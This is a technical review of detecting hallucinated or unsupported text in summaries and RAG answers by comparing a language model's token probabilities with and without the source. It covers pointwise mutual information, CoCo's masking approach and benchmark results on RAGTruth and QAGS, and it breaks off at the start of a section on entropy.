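# Detecting unsupported text by comparing a language model's predictions with and without the source document

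## What a model's predictions with and without a source can show

Comparing a language model's predictions with and without a source document is a way to find statements that the document does not support. The text being checked may be a summary, a reply in a conversation or an answer to a question, and the source is whatever it should be based on, such as a news article, a user's file or passages retrieved by a search system. A language model, which assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, scores the finished text twice, once with the document in its input and once without. The text probably draws on the document if the document makes its words much more probable, but the words may have come from elsewhere if their probabilities hardly change.

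Much of the recent work concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages for a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RT4CHART* that models add details and get things wrong even when the right passage is in the prompt. An unsupported sentence can be as fluent as a supported one. A trained checker, a separate model that judges whether a source supports a statement, can look for such sentences, but it must first be trained on labelled data. Comparing a model's predictions with and without the source needs no labels to produce a score, but it requires a model whose probabilities an outsider can read.

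### Supported and true

Text is grounded if the source document supports it and unsupported otherwise. Either kind can be true or false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London. One model's summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is also unsupported but false, since no Conservative MP has that name.

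Text grounded in a source can still be false, because the source may be wrong. For one test in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the passages to include plausible errors, such as altered dates and places. An answer that repeats one of these errors is faithful to its source but factually wrong.

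How often unsupported text is also false depends heavily on the model and the task. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators examine single-sentence summaries of 500 articles, written by models of that time. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the details that the models had added from outside the article were wrong. Of the claims that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 91.0% were true but only 37.3% had support in the retrieved passages, so more than half must have been true but unsupported. The prompt was written to draw as many details from the model's own knowledge as from the passages, so these figures don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary RAG.

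Researchers disagree about whether a detector should look for text that is false or text that the source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues accept additions to a summary if they are true, because a good summary may use background knowledge. Fadeeva and colleagues go further and argue that in RAG, too, a correct statement isn't a hallucination just because the retrieved passages lack it. Yu and colleagues take the opposite view for systems whose documents are the authoritative record. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the answer should come from the current policy, because such details differ between plans and change over time, and what a model learned in training may be out of date.

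Authors define "hallucination" differently. Maynez and colleagues apply the word to any span that the article does not support, whereas Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, reserve it for false or fabricated information. The first definition suits this method better, because removing the document can show only whether the text depends on it. A sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong passage will pass, as Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*.

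Unsupported text comes in two kinds, which affect the scores differently. It can be a baseless addition, which is information missing from the source, or a contradiction of the source. Yu and colleagues illustrate both with a document about a free trial that restricts the offer to new users. An answer contradicts the document by extending the offer to all users, and makes a baseless addition by promising priority email support, which the document does not mention. Maynez and colleagues had earlier classified errors differently, as intrinsic if they garble material from the article and extrinsic if they do not draw on the article. "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" counts as intrinsic because its terms come from the article, even though the article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. Intrinsic errors therefore overlap with contradictions but are not always contradictions.

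### Scoring a finished text twice

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the text so far. To write, it picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

In re-scoring, a model called the scorer computes the probability of each token in an existing text, without generating or sampling any tokens. Because every token is available in advance, the scorer can process the whole text in a single pass.

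The second pass uses exactly the same words as the first, but without the source. Fadeeva and colleagues describe this procedure, which keeps the original tokens, deletes the retrieved passages from the input and runs the model forward once more. If the model instead generated a fresh answer without the document, that answer might differ in wording, length and content, and there would be no common tokens to compare. Fadeeva and colleagues use the probability of a claim without the passages for a different purpose, as a hint of whether an unsupported claim is nevertheless true. This probability reflects model memory, meaning what the scorer learned in training and can predict without the source.

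The model that scores a text can be different from the one that wrote it. Nandwani and colleagues scored replies from three dialogue systems with eight off-the-shelf models from the BLOOM and GPT-2 families, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The F1 score, which combines a detector's precision with its recall, varied by only 0.02 across the eight scorers. In Bouke's experiments, none of the six scorers wrote the answers being tested. This is useful because companies often sell access to a model without exposing its probabilities. An auditor can score a closed model's text with an open model, but the scorer must be open. The two ready-made estimators in *lm_polygraph.estimators.pointwise_mutual_information module*, part of the LM-Polygraph software library for measuring model uncertainty, work only with "white-box" models, whose internal outputs the user can read.

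The result shows how much the scorer depends on the document, and Bouke warns that the writer's dependence may differ. Suppose the writer produced a fact from memory and a smaller scorer lacks that fact. The document will then greatly raise the probability the scorer assigns to the fact, even though the writer never used the document. This is acceptable for checking whether the document supports the sentence, but not for finding out where the writer got it. Bouke also notes that removing text shortens the input and shifts the position of every later token, which can change probabilities slightly for reasons unrelated to content.

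### Pointwise mutual information

Information theory supplies a name for the comparison. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would if they were independent. Let r be the response and d the source document. Then

PMI(r; d) = log ( P(r, d) / ( P(r) · P(d) ) )

If r and d are independent, their joint probability P(r, d) equals P(r)P(d), so the ratio of the two is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm is positive when r and d occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative when they do so less often.

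A response usually follows a question or a conversation, here called h. Conditional PMI takes h as given throughout:

PMI(r; d | h) = log ( P(r, d | h) / ( P(r | h) · P(d | h) ) )

In this form the quantity looks impractical, since it calls for the probability of an entire document. The definition of conditional probability gets rid of that term. The joint probability factors as P(r, d | h) = P(r | d, h) · P(d | h). After substitution, P(d | h) stands above and below the line and cancels:

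PMI(r; d | h) = log ( P(r | d, h) / P(r | h) )

Re-scoring a response gives its probability with the document and its probability without it. Nandwani and colleagues measure faithfulness as the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. A positive value means that the document made the response more probable, and a value near zero means that the response was about as probable without it.

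The model should see the user's question both with and without the document, because short replies make little sense alone. In an example from Nandwani and colleagues, a user asks whether a social security account is free of charge, and the document confirms that it is. The reply "Yes, of course" shares no informative words with the document. It becomes a claim that the document can make more or less probable only when it is read with the question.

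Because a probability cannot exceed 1, PMI can never be larger than −log P(r | h). Text that is already nearly certain without the document can therefore have a PMI only slightly above zero, however well the document supports it. PMI has no lower bound. The cancellation in the formula is exact only if both probabilities come from one consistent joint distribution, and a language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to. The model computes P(r | h) from a prompt that lacks the document, not by averaging over all the documents that could have been there. The score is thus an estimate of PMI, and its quality depends on how reasonable the scorer's predictions are when the document is missing.

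The score of a whole response splits into contributions from its tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a response of n tokens r₁ … rₙ,

PMI(r; d | h) = Σₜ ( log P(rₜ | d, h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) )

Each term is the conditional PMI of one token. A detector can add up the terms over a word, a sentence or the whole answer, so two passes of the model are enough to score every sentence in a long text. A weakness of the formula is that both passes include the earlier tokens of the response. Any information those tokens contain about the document also improves the predictions made without it, so the difference between the two passes can shrink over several tokens.

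### Likelihood gap and perplexity

A sum over tokens tends to grow with length, which would make a long sentence look better grounded than a short one. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the likelihood gap:

gap = PMI(r; d | h) / n

A sentence's mean gain from the source is its mean log-probability per token with the source minus the mean without it. This average can hide a single unsupported word. If nineteen tokens of a sentence each gain 1.0 from the source and an invented twentieth gains nothing, the mean gain is still 0.95.

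Perplexity is a more familiar measure and needs only one pass. It is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σₜ log P(rₜ | d, h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the scorer gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 100 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was 1 in 100. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Perplexity alone cannot show whether a word was predictable because of the document or because of the model's memory. The gap addresses this by comparing the two conditions, and is the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexity without the source to the perplexity with it.

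### A clinic in Lyon

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a source document reports that a clinic opened in Lyon and mentions that Lyon is in France. The words in the table come from different answers. For simplicity, each entry counts as a single token, and logarithms are natural.

| Words in the answer | Relation to the source | Probability with source | Probability without source | Log of the ratio |
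|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | supported | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| "forty beds" | baseless addition | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "Nice" | contradiction | 0.002 | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| "France" | supported, and in model memory | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

"Lyon" behaves as the method requires. Without the document, the clinic could be in any city, and with it, the probability of "Lyon" rises thirtyfold (ln 30 = 3.40). "Nice" competes for the same place in the sentence, so the document lowers its probability and its score is negative. A detector that looked only at the size of the change would find a large one and might pass the contradiction as grounded. Bouke proposes a signed version of the score because removing the source can make a contradiction more probable.

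The other two rows have similarly low scores for different reasons. "Forty beds" is invented and scores 0. The document fully supports "France", which scores 0.02. Its probability without the source is 0.97, so its score could not have exceeded 0.03 whatever the document contained. A low score can mean that the document offers no support or that the scorer could predict the text without it, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Bouke's later tests link the method's weakest results to answers that a scorer can produce from memory.

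Perplexity would work fairly well on this table. With the source in view, it is 1.0 for "France", 1.7 for "Lyon", 100 for "forty beds" and 500 for "Nice", so both unsupported items rank last. This works because the invented detail happens to be improbable. Suppose an answer called the clinic "new", the document gave no basis for the word, and its probability was 0.70 in both passes. Its perplexity would be 1.4, lower than that of the supported "Lyon", but its gap would be 0. The second pass is worth running to catch plausible but unsupported additions like this one.

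The gap can mislead in the opposite direction when an invented detail fits the document's topic. If the document had mentioned hospital wards, the probability of "forty beds" might have risen from 0.01 to 0.03, giving a score of 1.10, even though nothing in the document supported the number. Bouke lists this topic priming among the method's failure modes.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging text. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported item as more suspicious than a random grounded one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has two unsupported and two grounded entries, which makes four pairs to compare. If a lower score means more suspicion, all four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1. In one pair, however,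 the scores are only 0 and 0.02. If the probability of "forty beds" with the source rose from 0.01 to 0.0103, its score would become 0.03, which would reverse that pair's order and lower the AUC to 0.75.

The AUC does not depend on how common unsupported text is, which makes results from a balanced test set easier to compare. For the same reason, an operator cannot work out from the AUC how many false alarms to expect in a stream of mostly grounded sentences. The operator also still has to choose a threshold for the detector.

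### RAGTruth

Measuring an AUC requires text whose unsupported parts people have already marked. Several of the later studies use RAGTruth, a collection of RAG outputs that Niu and colleagues released in 2024. It covers summarization, question answering and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured records into prose. Each item contains a query, the source documents, a model's answer and the spans that annotators marked as unsupported. *LUMINA* (2025) reports 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. Six models answered every query: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there are 2,965 sets of query and documents. According to *CORTEX* (2026), the question-answering part has 5,934 responses, about a third of the total, and consists of everyday questions.

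RAGTruth's labels separate baseless information, which adds details absent from the documents, from evident conflict, which contradicts them. The labels measure whether the documents support a statement, so a true statement still counts as unsupported if the documents do not back it. Because the annotators marked spans of text, researchers can test a detector on whole answers, sentences or single tokens. Bouke, for instance, counts a sentence as unsupported when it overlaps a marked span. *CORTEX* describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG collection with human labels fine enough for testing individual tokens. The alternative it uses, HalluRAG, has sentence-level labels assigned by GPT-4o.

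RAGTruth's six models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may make different mistakes. *LUMINA* adds a test set of answers from the later Llama3-8B, which other researchers had annotated.

The labels are a more serious worry, because the annotators missed many unsupported spans. Yu and colleagues report that when a second team had two independent annotators recheck 408 of the responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues' own broader revision, of 2,675 responses, found 1.68 times as many cases as the original labels. If a detector correctly flags one of the missed spans, the original labels count it as a false alarm.

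If a share q of the items labeled grounded is actually unsupported, and these missed spans score like the marked ones, a detector with a true AUC of A will have a measured AUC of (1 − q) · A + q · 0.5. With A at 0.85 and q at 0.10, the measured AUC is about 0.82. An AUC on the original labels may therefore understate a detector's ability, and results on the original and revised labels do not belong in the same ranking.

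## 2016 to 2021: From generic replies to scoring summaries with the source masked

Researchers used the comparison to choose chatbot replies before anyone used it to check finished text. Neural conversation models of the mid-2010s tended to give safe replies such as "I don't know" whatever the user had written. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, first posted in 2015 and revised in 2016, Li, Galley and colleagues attributed these replies to the objective the models used to choose them.

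### Mutual information against bland replies

Let S be the user's message and T a candidate reply. The usual objective picks the T with the highest log P(T | S). "I don't know" is a passable answer to a great many messages, so it is fairly probable after almost any of them. A specific reply has to share its probability with all the other specific replies that would have done just as well. Li and colleagues therefore borrowed maximum mutual information, a criterion from speech recognition, and subtracted the reply's probability without the message:

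score(T) = log P(T | S) − λ · log P(T)

With λ at 0 this is the usual objective, and with λ at 1 it is the PMI of message and reply. As an invented example, suppose the message is "Where did you grow up?" and the reply "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 both with and without it. "In a village near Porto" has a probability of 0.001 with the message and 0.00001 without. With λ at 0, "I don't know" scores −3.9 and the village reply scores −6.9. With λ at 1, the scores are 0 and 4.6. The village reply scores higher for any λ above about 0.39.

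Bayes' rule gives another way to read the objective. Since P(T) = P(T | S) · P(S) / P(S | T), the score equals

(1 − λ) · log P(T | S) + λ · log P(S | T) − λ · log P(S)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so λ adds a reward for replies from which one could guess the message. "I don't know" gets little of this reward because it gives almost no clue to the message.

Subtracting log P(T) penalises fluent text as well as bland text, so a search for the best-scoring reply can select an ungrammatical one because its probability under the language model is low. Li and colleagues dealt with this by penalising only the first words of a reply. They had noticed that the message influences the predictions less as the reply goes on, while the general word patterns learned by the language model influence them more, so the opening words matter most for variety. The new objective made replies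 more diverse and improved both human ratings and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written replies.

The grammar problem affects a detector less, because a detector scores existing text instead of searching for text that maximises the score. The fading influence of the input is still a problem, because later words may show little dependence on a source that supports them. A conversational message also differs from a source document. A reply that depends on the message is relevant to it, but the message usually contains no evidence for what the reply asserts.

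### A language model that never sees the source

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, applied a similar comparison to documents and the text meant to be based on them. Her data came from WikiBio, which pairs each table of facts about a person with a sentence from that person's biography. Heuristic rules had produced the pairs, and earlier researchers had found that 62% of the sentences contained information missing from the table. A model trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported details because its training examples contain them.

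To find the noisy pairs, Filippova trained two models of the same design, LM on the sentences alone and LMₓ on the same sentences with their tables. Both models then scored each training sentence. If the next word is a month of birth, LM spreads its probability over all twelve months, while LMₓ puts nearly all of it on the month in the table. LMₓ therefore gives that month a higher probability than LM does, but an unsupported word gets a higher probability from LM. For example, a sentence might continue "is a french writer" when the table lists the profession but no nationality. After "is a", LMₓ puts most of its probability on the profession. LM spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities, so it gives "french" a higher probability than LMₓ does.

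The score for a table x and a sentence y is the share of tokens that meet two conditions:

hal_LM(x, y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ [ ŷₜ ≠ yₜ and P_LM(yₜ) > P_LMₓ(yₜ) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens, ŷₜ is the token to which LMₓ gives the highest probability at position t, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If "french" is the only token that meets both conditions in a ten-token sentence, the score is 0.1. The first condition excludes tokens that LMₓ already ranks first, because it means little if LM gives them a slightly higher probability. The second holds exactly when the token's PMI with the table is negative. The score doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a token whose probability falls from 0.02 to 0.019 with the table counts as much as one that falls to 0.0001.

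The previous section's invented table gave a baseless addition a PMI of 0, but the "french" example shows why the PMI may well be negative. The probabilities of all possible words at a position add up to 1, so when the source makes some words more likely, it must make others less likely. How much an unsupported word's probability falls depends on how strongly the source favors other words at that position.

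Filippova kept the noisy pairs. In a separate test, a model trained only on the cleanest 20% of the data, as measured by word overlap, covered too little of the tables. She sorted the pairs by score into five equal groups and put a tag in front of each table to show its group. The model learned what sentences with each tag look like. After training, it always received the tag for the least noise when it wrote sentences.

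She also tried a simpler score, the share of words in the sentence that do not occur in the table. Human raters judged 200 outputs from each system.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no tags | 51% | 67% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Tags from hal_LM | 66% | 80% | 96% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 93% | 4.3 |

Word overlap thus scored ten points higher on strict faithfulness. Part of this lead may come from its shorter sentences, which averaged 17.8 tokens against 18.7 for hal_LM and conveyed slightly less of the table. The lead shrinks to two points if "mostly faithful" outputs also count. The advantage of hal_LM is that it does not require the source and text to share words. Filippova cites a sentence that calls Ozren Nedoklan "a yugoslav footballer and manager". The table has no occupation field, so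 word overlap rates the sentence as noisy. Its hal_LM is zero because LMₓ can predict both occupations from the club names and the years as manager. The word "yugoslav" is also missing from the table but did not raise the score. A zero can therefore reflect a plausible inference as well as an explicit statement in the table.

The score was used only to label training examples, never to evaluate outputs. The rise from 51% to 66% shows that the labels were useful for training, but it does not measure how often hal_LM correctly identifies an unsupported word.

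### The causal argument for CoCo

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) aimed to score the outputs themselves in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. Their metric, CoCo (short for Counterfactual Consistency), rates how well a summary agrees with its article. They attribute made-up content in summaries to a tendency learned in training, which they call the language prior. If "green leaves" is a common phrase in the training data, a model may write it even when the article is about red maple leaves. The language prior overlaps with what this report calls model memory, but it also includes grammar and ordinary phrasing.

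They draw the process as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An event and the language prior together produce the article, and the article and the language prior together produce the summary. Only the arrow from article to summary is of interest. Write Y(x, k) for the outcome with article x and language prior k, and mark an absent cause with a star. Then

total effect = Y(x, k) − Y(x\*, k\*)

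effect of the language prior = Y(x\*, k) − Y(x\*, k\*)

and subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves

effect of the article = Y(x, k) − Y(x\*, k)

Xie and colleagues also compare a model's predictions with and without the source. They consider the seemingly more direct method, switching off the language prior and varying only the article, impractical because nobody can run a summariser without its knowledge of language.

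However, the subtraction does not fully separate the two causes. It measures the article's effect on a model that still has its language prior, so it includes effects that require both. If a person's name in the article leads the model to add a fact about them that it learned in training, the subtraction attributes that fact to the article.

### Masking instead of deleting

Xie and colleagues advise against estimating Y(x\*, k) by giving the summariser an empty article, because it has always had an article in training. Without one, they write, it can assign almost zero probability to every token of the summary. The second term of the subtraction would then be close to zero, leaving only the probability with the article, which still includes the language prior that the subtraction was supposed to remove.

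Other evidence from the same year suggests that an empty input does not always have this result. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) uses BART, a widely used encoder-decoder model. It compares a BART summariser given the full article with the same summariser given no article, and with a version of BART that had neither summarisation training nor the article. Xu and Durrett report that the summariser works well with no input. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, both models without the article came close to the full summariser's predictions for 17.6% of the tokens, and neither did for 69.6%.

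Some of their examples from CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with longer summaries, still support the warning. After "Danny Welbeck was named man of the", the summariser with the article gave "match" a probability of 0.99. Without the article, it gave 0.99 to "year". The untrained version, also without the article, gave 0.99 to "match". The article therefore raises the probability of "match" by nearly 1 or nearly 0, depending on which model supplies the probability without it. Such cases are uncommon (2.5% of the tokens on XSum, more on CNN/Daily Mail), but they show that removing the source from a specialised model can produce confident predictions that a general language model would not share. Filippova avoided this difficulty by training a separate model without the source, which required a suitable collection of texts.

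CoCo hides only the parts of the article that bear on the summary, and leaves the rest in place. Xie and colleagues tested four widths of mask:

- token: the relevant word alone
- span: five successive tokens with the relevant word in the middle
- sentence: the whole sentence around the word
- document: the entire article

One of their articles reports that people with a variation in a gene called PDSS2 drink fewer cups of coffee, and the next sentence says the gene reduces the ability of cells to break down caffeine. In the summary, researchers have identified "a gene that appears to curb coffee consumption". For the word "gene", a span mask hides "in a gene called PDSS2" in the first sentence and "suggests the gene reduces cell" in the second, while a sentence mask hides both sentences in full. The masks for all the relevant words are applied to one copy of the article, so a summary still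 needs only two passes.

Because the rest of the article remains visible, the masked pass measures the language prior plus whatever the visible text suggests. This can help with topic priming, because visible sentences on the subject raise an invented detail's probability in both passes, and their influence cancels. But paraphrases can be misjudged. The span mask is centred on the summary's word, so that word has to occur in the article, and "curb" does not occur in the coffee article. If no other mask covers the passage that supports a paraphrased word, the word's probability stays high and it looks ungrounded.

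### Key tokens and the formula

CoCo counts only key tokens, such as nouns and verbs, which a standard part-of-speech tagger picks out. Xie and colleagues argue that conjunctions and symbols are so predictable that they would dominate the score. The ignored words stay in the text, so the model still uses them to predict later words. The choice of key tokens can depend on the task. For example, a metric for radiology reports might count only the names of diseases.

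With Y′ for the key tokens of the summary, X for the article and X′ for the masked article, the formula is

CoCo = (1/|Y′|) · Σ ( P(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − P(yₜ | X′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over the tokens yₜ in Y′. Unlike PMI, it subtracts the probabilities themselves and not their logarithms, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. The consequences show up in the earlier example of the clinic in Lyon. "Lyon" rises from 0.02 to 0.60 and scores 0.58. The baseless "forty beds" scores 0. The contradiction "Nice", which falls from 0.01 to 0.002, scores −0.008. PMI gave "Nice" a clearly negative −1.61, whereas a difference of probabilities hardly distinguishes it from the baseless addition. The difference also undervalues rare words. A supported surname that rises from 0.0001 to 0.05 has a PMI of 6.2 but adds only 0.05 to CoCo.

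The scorer is a separate summariser, usually BART, because a model might favour its own output. In Xie and colleagues' example, the article reports that Tiger Woods declared himself ready to compete for a fifth Masters title after practising at Augusta National on Monday. The summary reads "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday". "Monday" scores 0.6346, "Augusta" 0.4115 and "American" 0.0251. Woods is American, but the article does not mention his nationality.

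A user would want this ranking. The reason for the low score is less certain because the example gives only the differences, so "American" may have been improbable in both passes or fairly probable in both. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model made the word up from the name "Tiger Woods" and its language prior. If so, the name in the article prompted the word, and masking the name could have made "American" look dependent on the article.

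### Agreement with human ratings

Xie and colleagues tested CoCo on three sets of summaries that people had rated for consistency with the article. Two come from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), which introduced the QAGS metric. QAGS-CNN/DM has 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and QAGS-XSUM has 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. From the third set, SummEval, they used 1,200 summaries with three expert ratings each. The results are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

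| Mask | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 55.8 | 19.0 | 42.7 |
| Span | 57.3 | 18.7 | 43.6 |
| Sentence | 58.8 | 24.1 | 42.0 |
| Document | 55.3 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| Best earlier metric in the comparison | 49.2 | 20.0 | 38.0 |

Masking whole sentences did best on the two QAGS sets, and masking spans did best on SummEval. Xie and colleagues explain why a mask can be too narrow or too wide. If only a word is masked, the model can often guess it from the words around it, so the word's probability stays high in the masked pass and a supported word gets a low score. If the whole document is masked, the model behaves almost as it would with an empty article. All the probabilities in the masked pass approach zero, so subtracting them barely changes the probabilities from the unmasked pass.

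That account is reasonable, but the figures only partly support it. On QAGS-XSUM, both the narrowest and the widest mask beat the span mask. The gaps are also small for sets of this size. With 239 summaries, a correlation near 20 has a standard error of about 6 points, although comparisons between masks are somewhat more precise because each mask was used to score the same summaries. On QAGS-CNN/DM, the document mask, which hides the whole source, scored only 3.6 points below the best mask, so the subtraction either still works when the source is fully hidden or contributes little to the score.

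The choice of scorer mattered about as much as the mask. With sentence masks, the correlation on QAGS-XSUM ranged from 17.9 for a summariser built on BERT to 24.1 for BART.

All the metrics did much worse on QAGS-XSUM. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* had reported the same pattern and attributed it to the more abstractive summaries, which reword the article more freely. The best correlation there, 24.1, means that CoCo accounts for about 6% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 35% on QAGS-CNN/DM.

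### What the subtraction adds

CoCo beat every metric it was compared with, but the comparison left out the most obvious baseline, CoCo's first pass alone. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses this score, which is the mean log-probability of a summary's tokens given the article, or the negative logarithm of perplexity. Because nothing is subtracted, the score still includes the language prior, so CoCo should do better if the causal argument is right.

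*BARTScore* reports 73.5 on QAGS-CNN/DM and 18.4 on QAGS-XSUM for a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail. The figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. For the QAGS metric on QAGS-CNN/DM, Xie and colleagues give a correlation of 31.4, while Yuan and colleagues give 54.5. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023), which also proposes its own metric, offers a better comparison because it reports results from its own runs of both CoCo and BARTScore.

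| Score | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo, sentence mask | 68 | 16 | 39 |
| CoCo, span mask | 64 | 22 | 40 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail | 73 | 19 | 35 |

BARTScore scores higher on one set and a version of CoCo scores higher on each of the others, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Compared with the original paper, CoCo's sentence mask scored 9 points higher on QAGS-CNN/DM and 8 points lower on QAGS-XSUM. These shifts are larger than the gaps between mask widths that the original paper tried to explain.

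Besides lacking the subtraction, BARTScore differs from CoCo in using logarithms and counting every token, and on QAGS-XSUM its scorer had been fine-tuned on different articles. CoCo's key-token filter could also account for part of any difference in results. Yuan and colleagues found that ignoring stop words, such as "the" and "of", was no better than weighting all tokens equally, but they tested this on a score without subtraction. A clean test would use the same scorer and key tokens to compare the mean probability given the article with the difference between the two passes. Neither the original comparison nor the 2023 one includes this test, so the evidence that subtracting the language prior improves a summary metric is still weak.

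She, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *CoP*, accept the subtraction but object to the masking. They argue that a masked article is unnatural text, so the second pass disturbs the model's language prior as well as hiding facts. It is also hard to decide which words to mask. They instead leave the article intact and add the summary itself to the input of the second pass. The model can then copy from the summary, so unsupported words become much more probable, while supported words change little because the article had already made them probable. CoP scored 73.0 on QAGS-CNN/DM and 26.6 on QAGS-XSUM, against 71.4 and 22.7 for BARTScore in the same comparison. The gain is modest on the first set and clearer on the second, where a model's expectations about language may matter more.

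### Dependence and consistency

CoCo assumes that a summary is more likely to be consistent with its article if the article, rather than the language prior, accounts for its words. Xie and colleagues claim only a tendency, and the correlations support that. A summary can depend on the article and still misstate it, or be consistent with the article without depending on it.

A word can agree with the article without depending on it, as "France" did in the clinic example. In an XSum example from Xu and Durrett, both the article and its summary mention Labour's Sadiq Khan. After "Sadiq", the word "Khan" had a probability of 0.99 both with the article and in a language model without it. After "David" at the start of the same summary, "Cameron" had a probability of 0.01 without the article and 0.99 with it. Only "Cameron" would receive a high score, although both names are correct.

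The opposite case is more serious for a detector because it lets errors through. One article describes a cricket team that was all out without scoring a run, and quotes an opponent who said that "all they needed to do was hit a wall to get one run". A summariser turned this into a boy who "hit one run in his first match". Ling, Xie and colleagues, who include CoCo's lead author, use the example to revise CoCo's account in *Enhancing Factual Consistency in Text Summarization via Counterfactual Debiasing*. They attribute the boy, who appears nowhere in the article, to the language prior. The run came from a passage in the article that had little to do with its main point, and they call this irrelevancy bias. Hiding the quotation would probably make "one run" much less probable, so CoCo would tend to score the mistake favourably.

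The intrinsic errors that Maynez and colleagues described in 2020 are similar. One summary of the article on Zac Goldsmith called his rival "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article does not confirm that Khan had ever held the office. In a football example from She and colleagues, a summary has Uganda knocked out of a tournament after a goalless draw with Uganda. CoCo rated that summary above a clumsy but consistent summary of another article. The published scores, −2.87 and −4.45, lie outside the range that CoCo's formula allows, so they must come from a variant of it, and the comparison is only suggestive.

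How much this matters depends on which errors a summariser makes. Most of the unsupported content that Maynez et al. found in one-sentence summaries did not draw on the article at all, and a test of dependence should catch that kind. She et al. cite a different annotation project in which entity errors were more frequent (36%) than content from outside the article (27%), with mistaken references, such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person, at 10%. An entity error can use names from the article, as in the Uganda example, so the test would often miss the errors of a summariser that mostly makes this kind.

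Ling and colleagues respond with a causal graph in which the article's important and irrelevant information have separate arrows to the summary. They hide only the important information in the second pass. The irrelevant information then affects both passes and its effect cancels out in the subtraction, so "one run" should no longer gain from the quotation. They use this method to steer a summariser as it writes, subtracting only a fraction of the second probability to keep the summary informative.

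When checking a finished text, it is hard to know which part of the article is important. Ling and colleagues define the important part as whatever is relevant to the correct summary, which a checker does not have. In practice, they hide the words the model attends to most as it predicts each token. If the model has misread the article, it may be attending to the wrong passage, and hiding that passage would again make the error look well supported.

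CoCo also averages over the summary, so a single serious mistake can have too little effect on the score. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* shows the same weakness in its own metric. In one example, a summary is correct except that it names a retiring cricketer as James Tremlett instead of Chris Tremlett. Human raters gave it 0, and the metric gave it 0.87. The paper notes that people mark a summary down sharply for a single mistake, while automatic metrics tend to reward it for the majority of details that are correct.

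## 2022: Uncertain predictions and entities absent from the source

Filippova and Xie et al. compared the two probabilities at every token they counted. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) compared them only where a summariser's next-token predictions were uncertain. They suspected that in those cases a summariser defaults to words common in its training data, whatever the article is about.

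### Entropy where unsupported text begins

They measured uncertainty by entropy. For an article x and the summary so far, the entropy of the next-token prediction is

H = −Σ P(y | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log P(y | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and log k if k tokens share it equally. A model that knew only that the next word was a month would have an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5 with natural logarithms. The value depends on the whole prediction and not on which token actually comes next.

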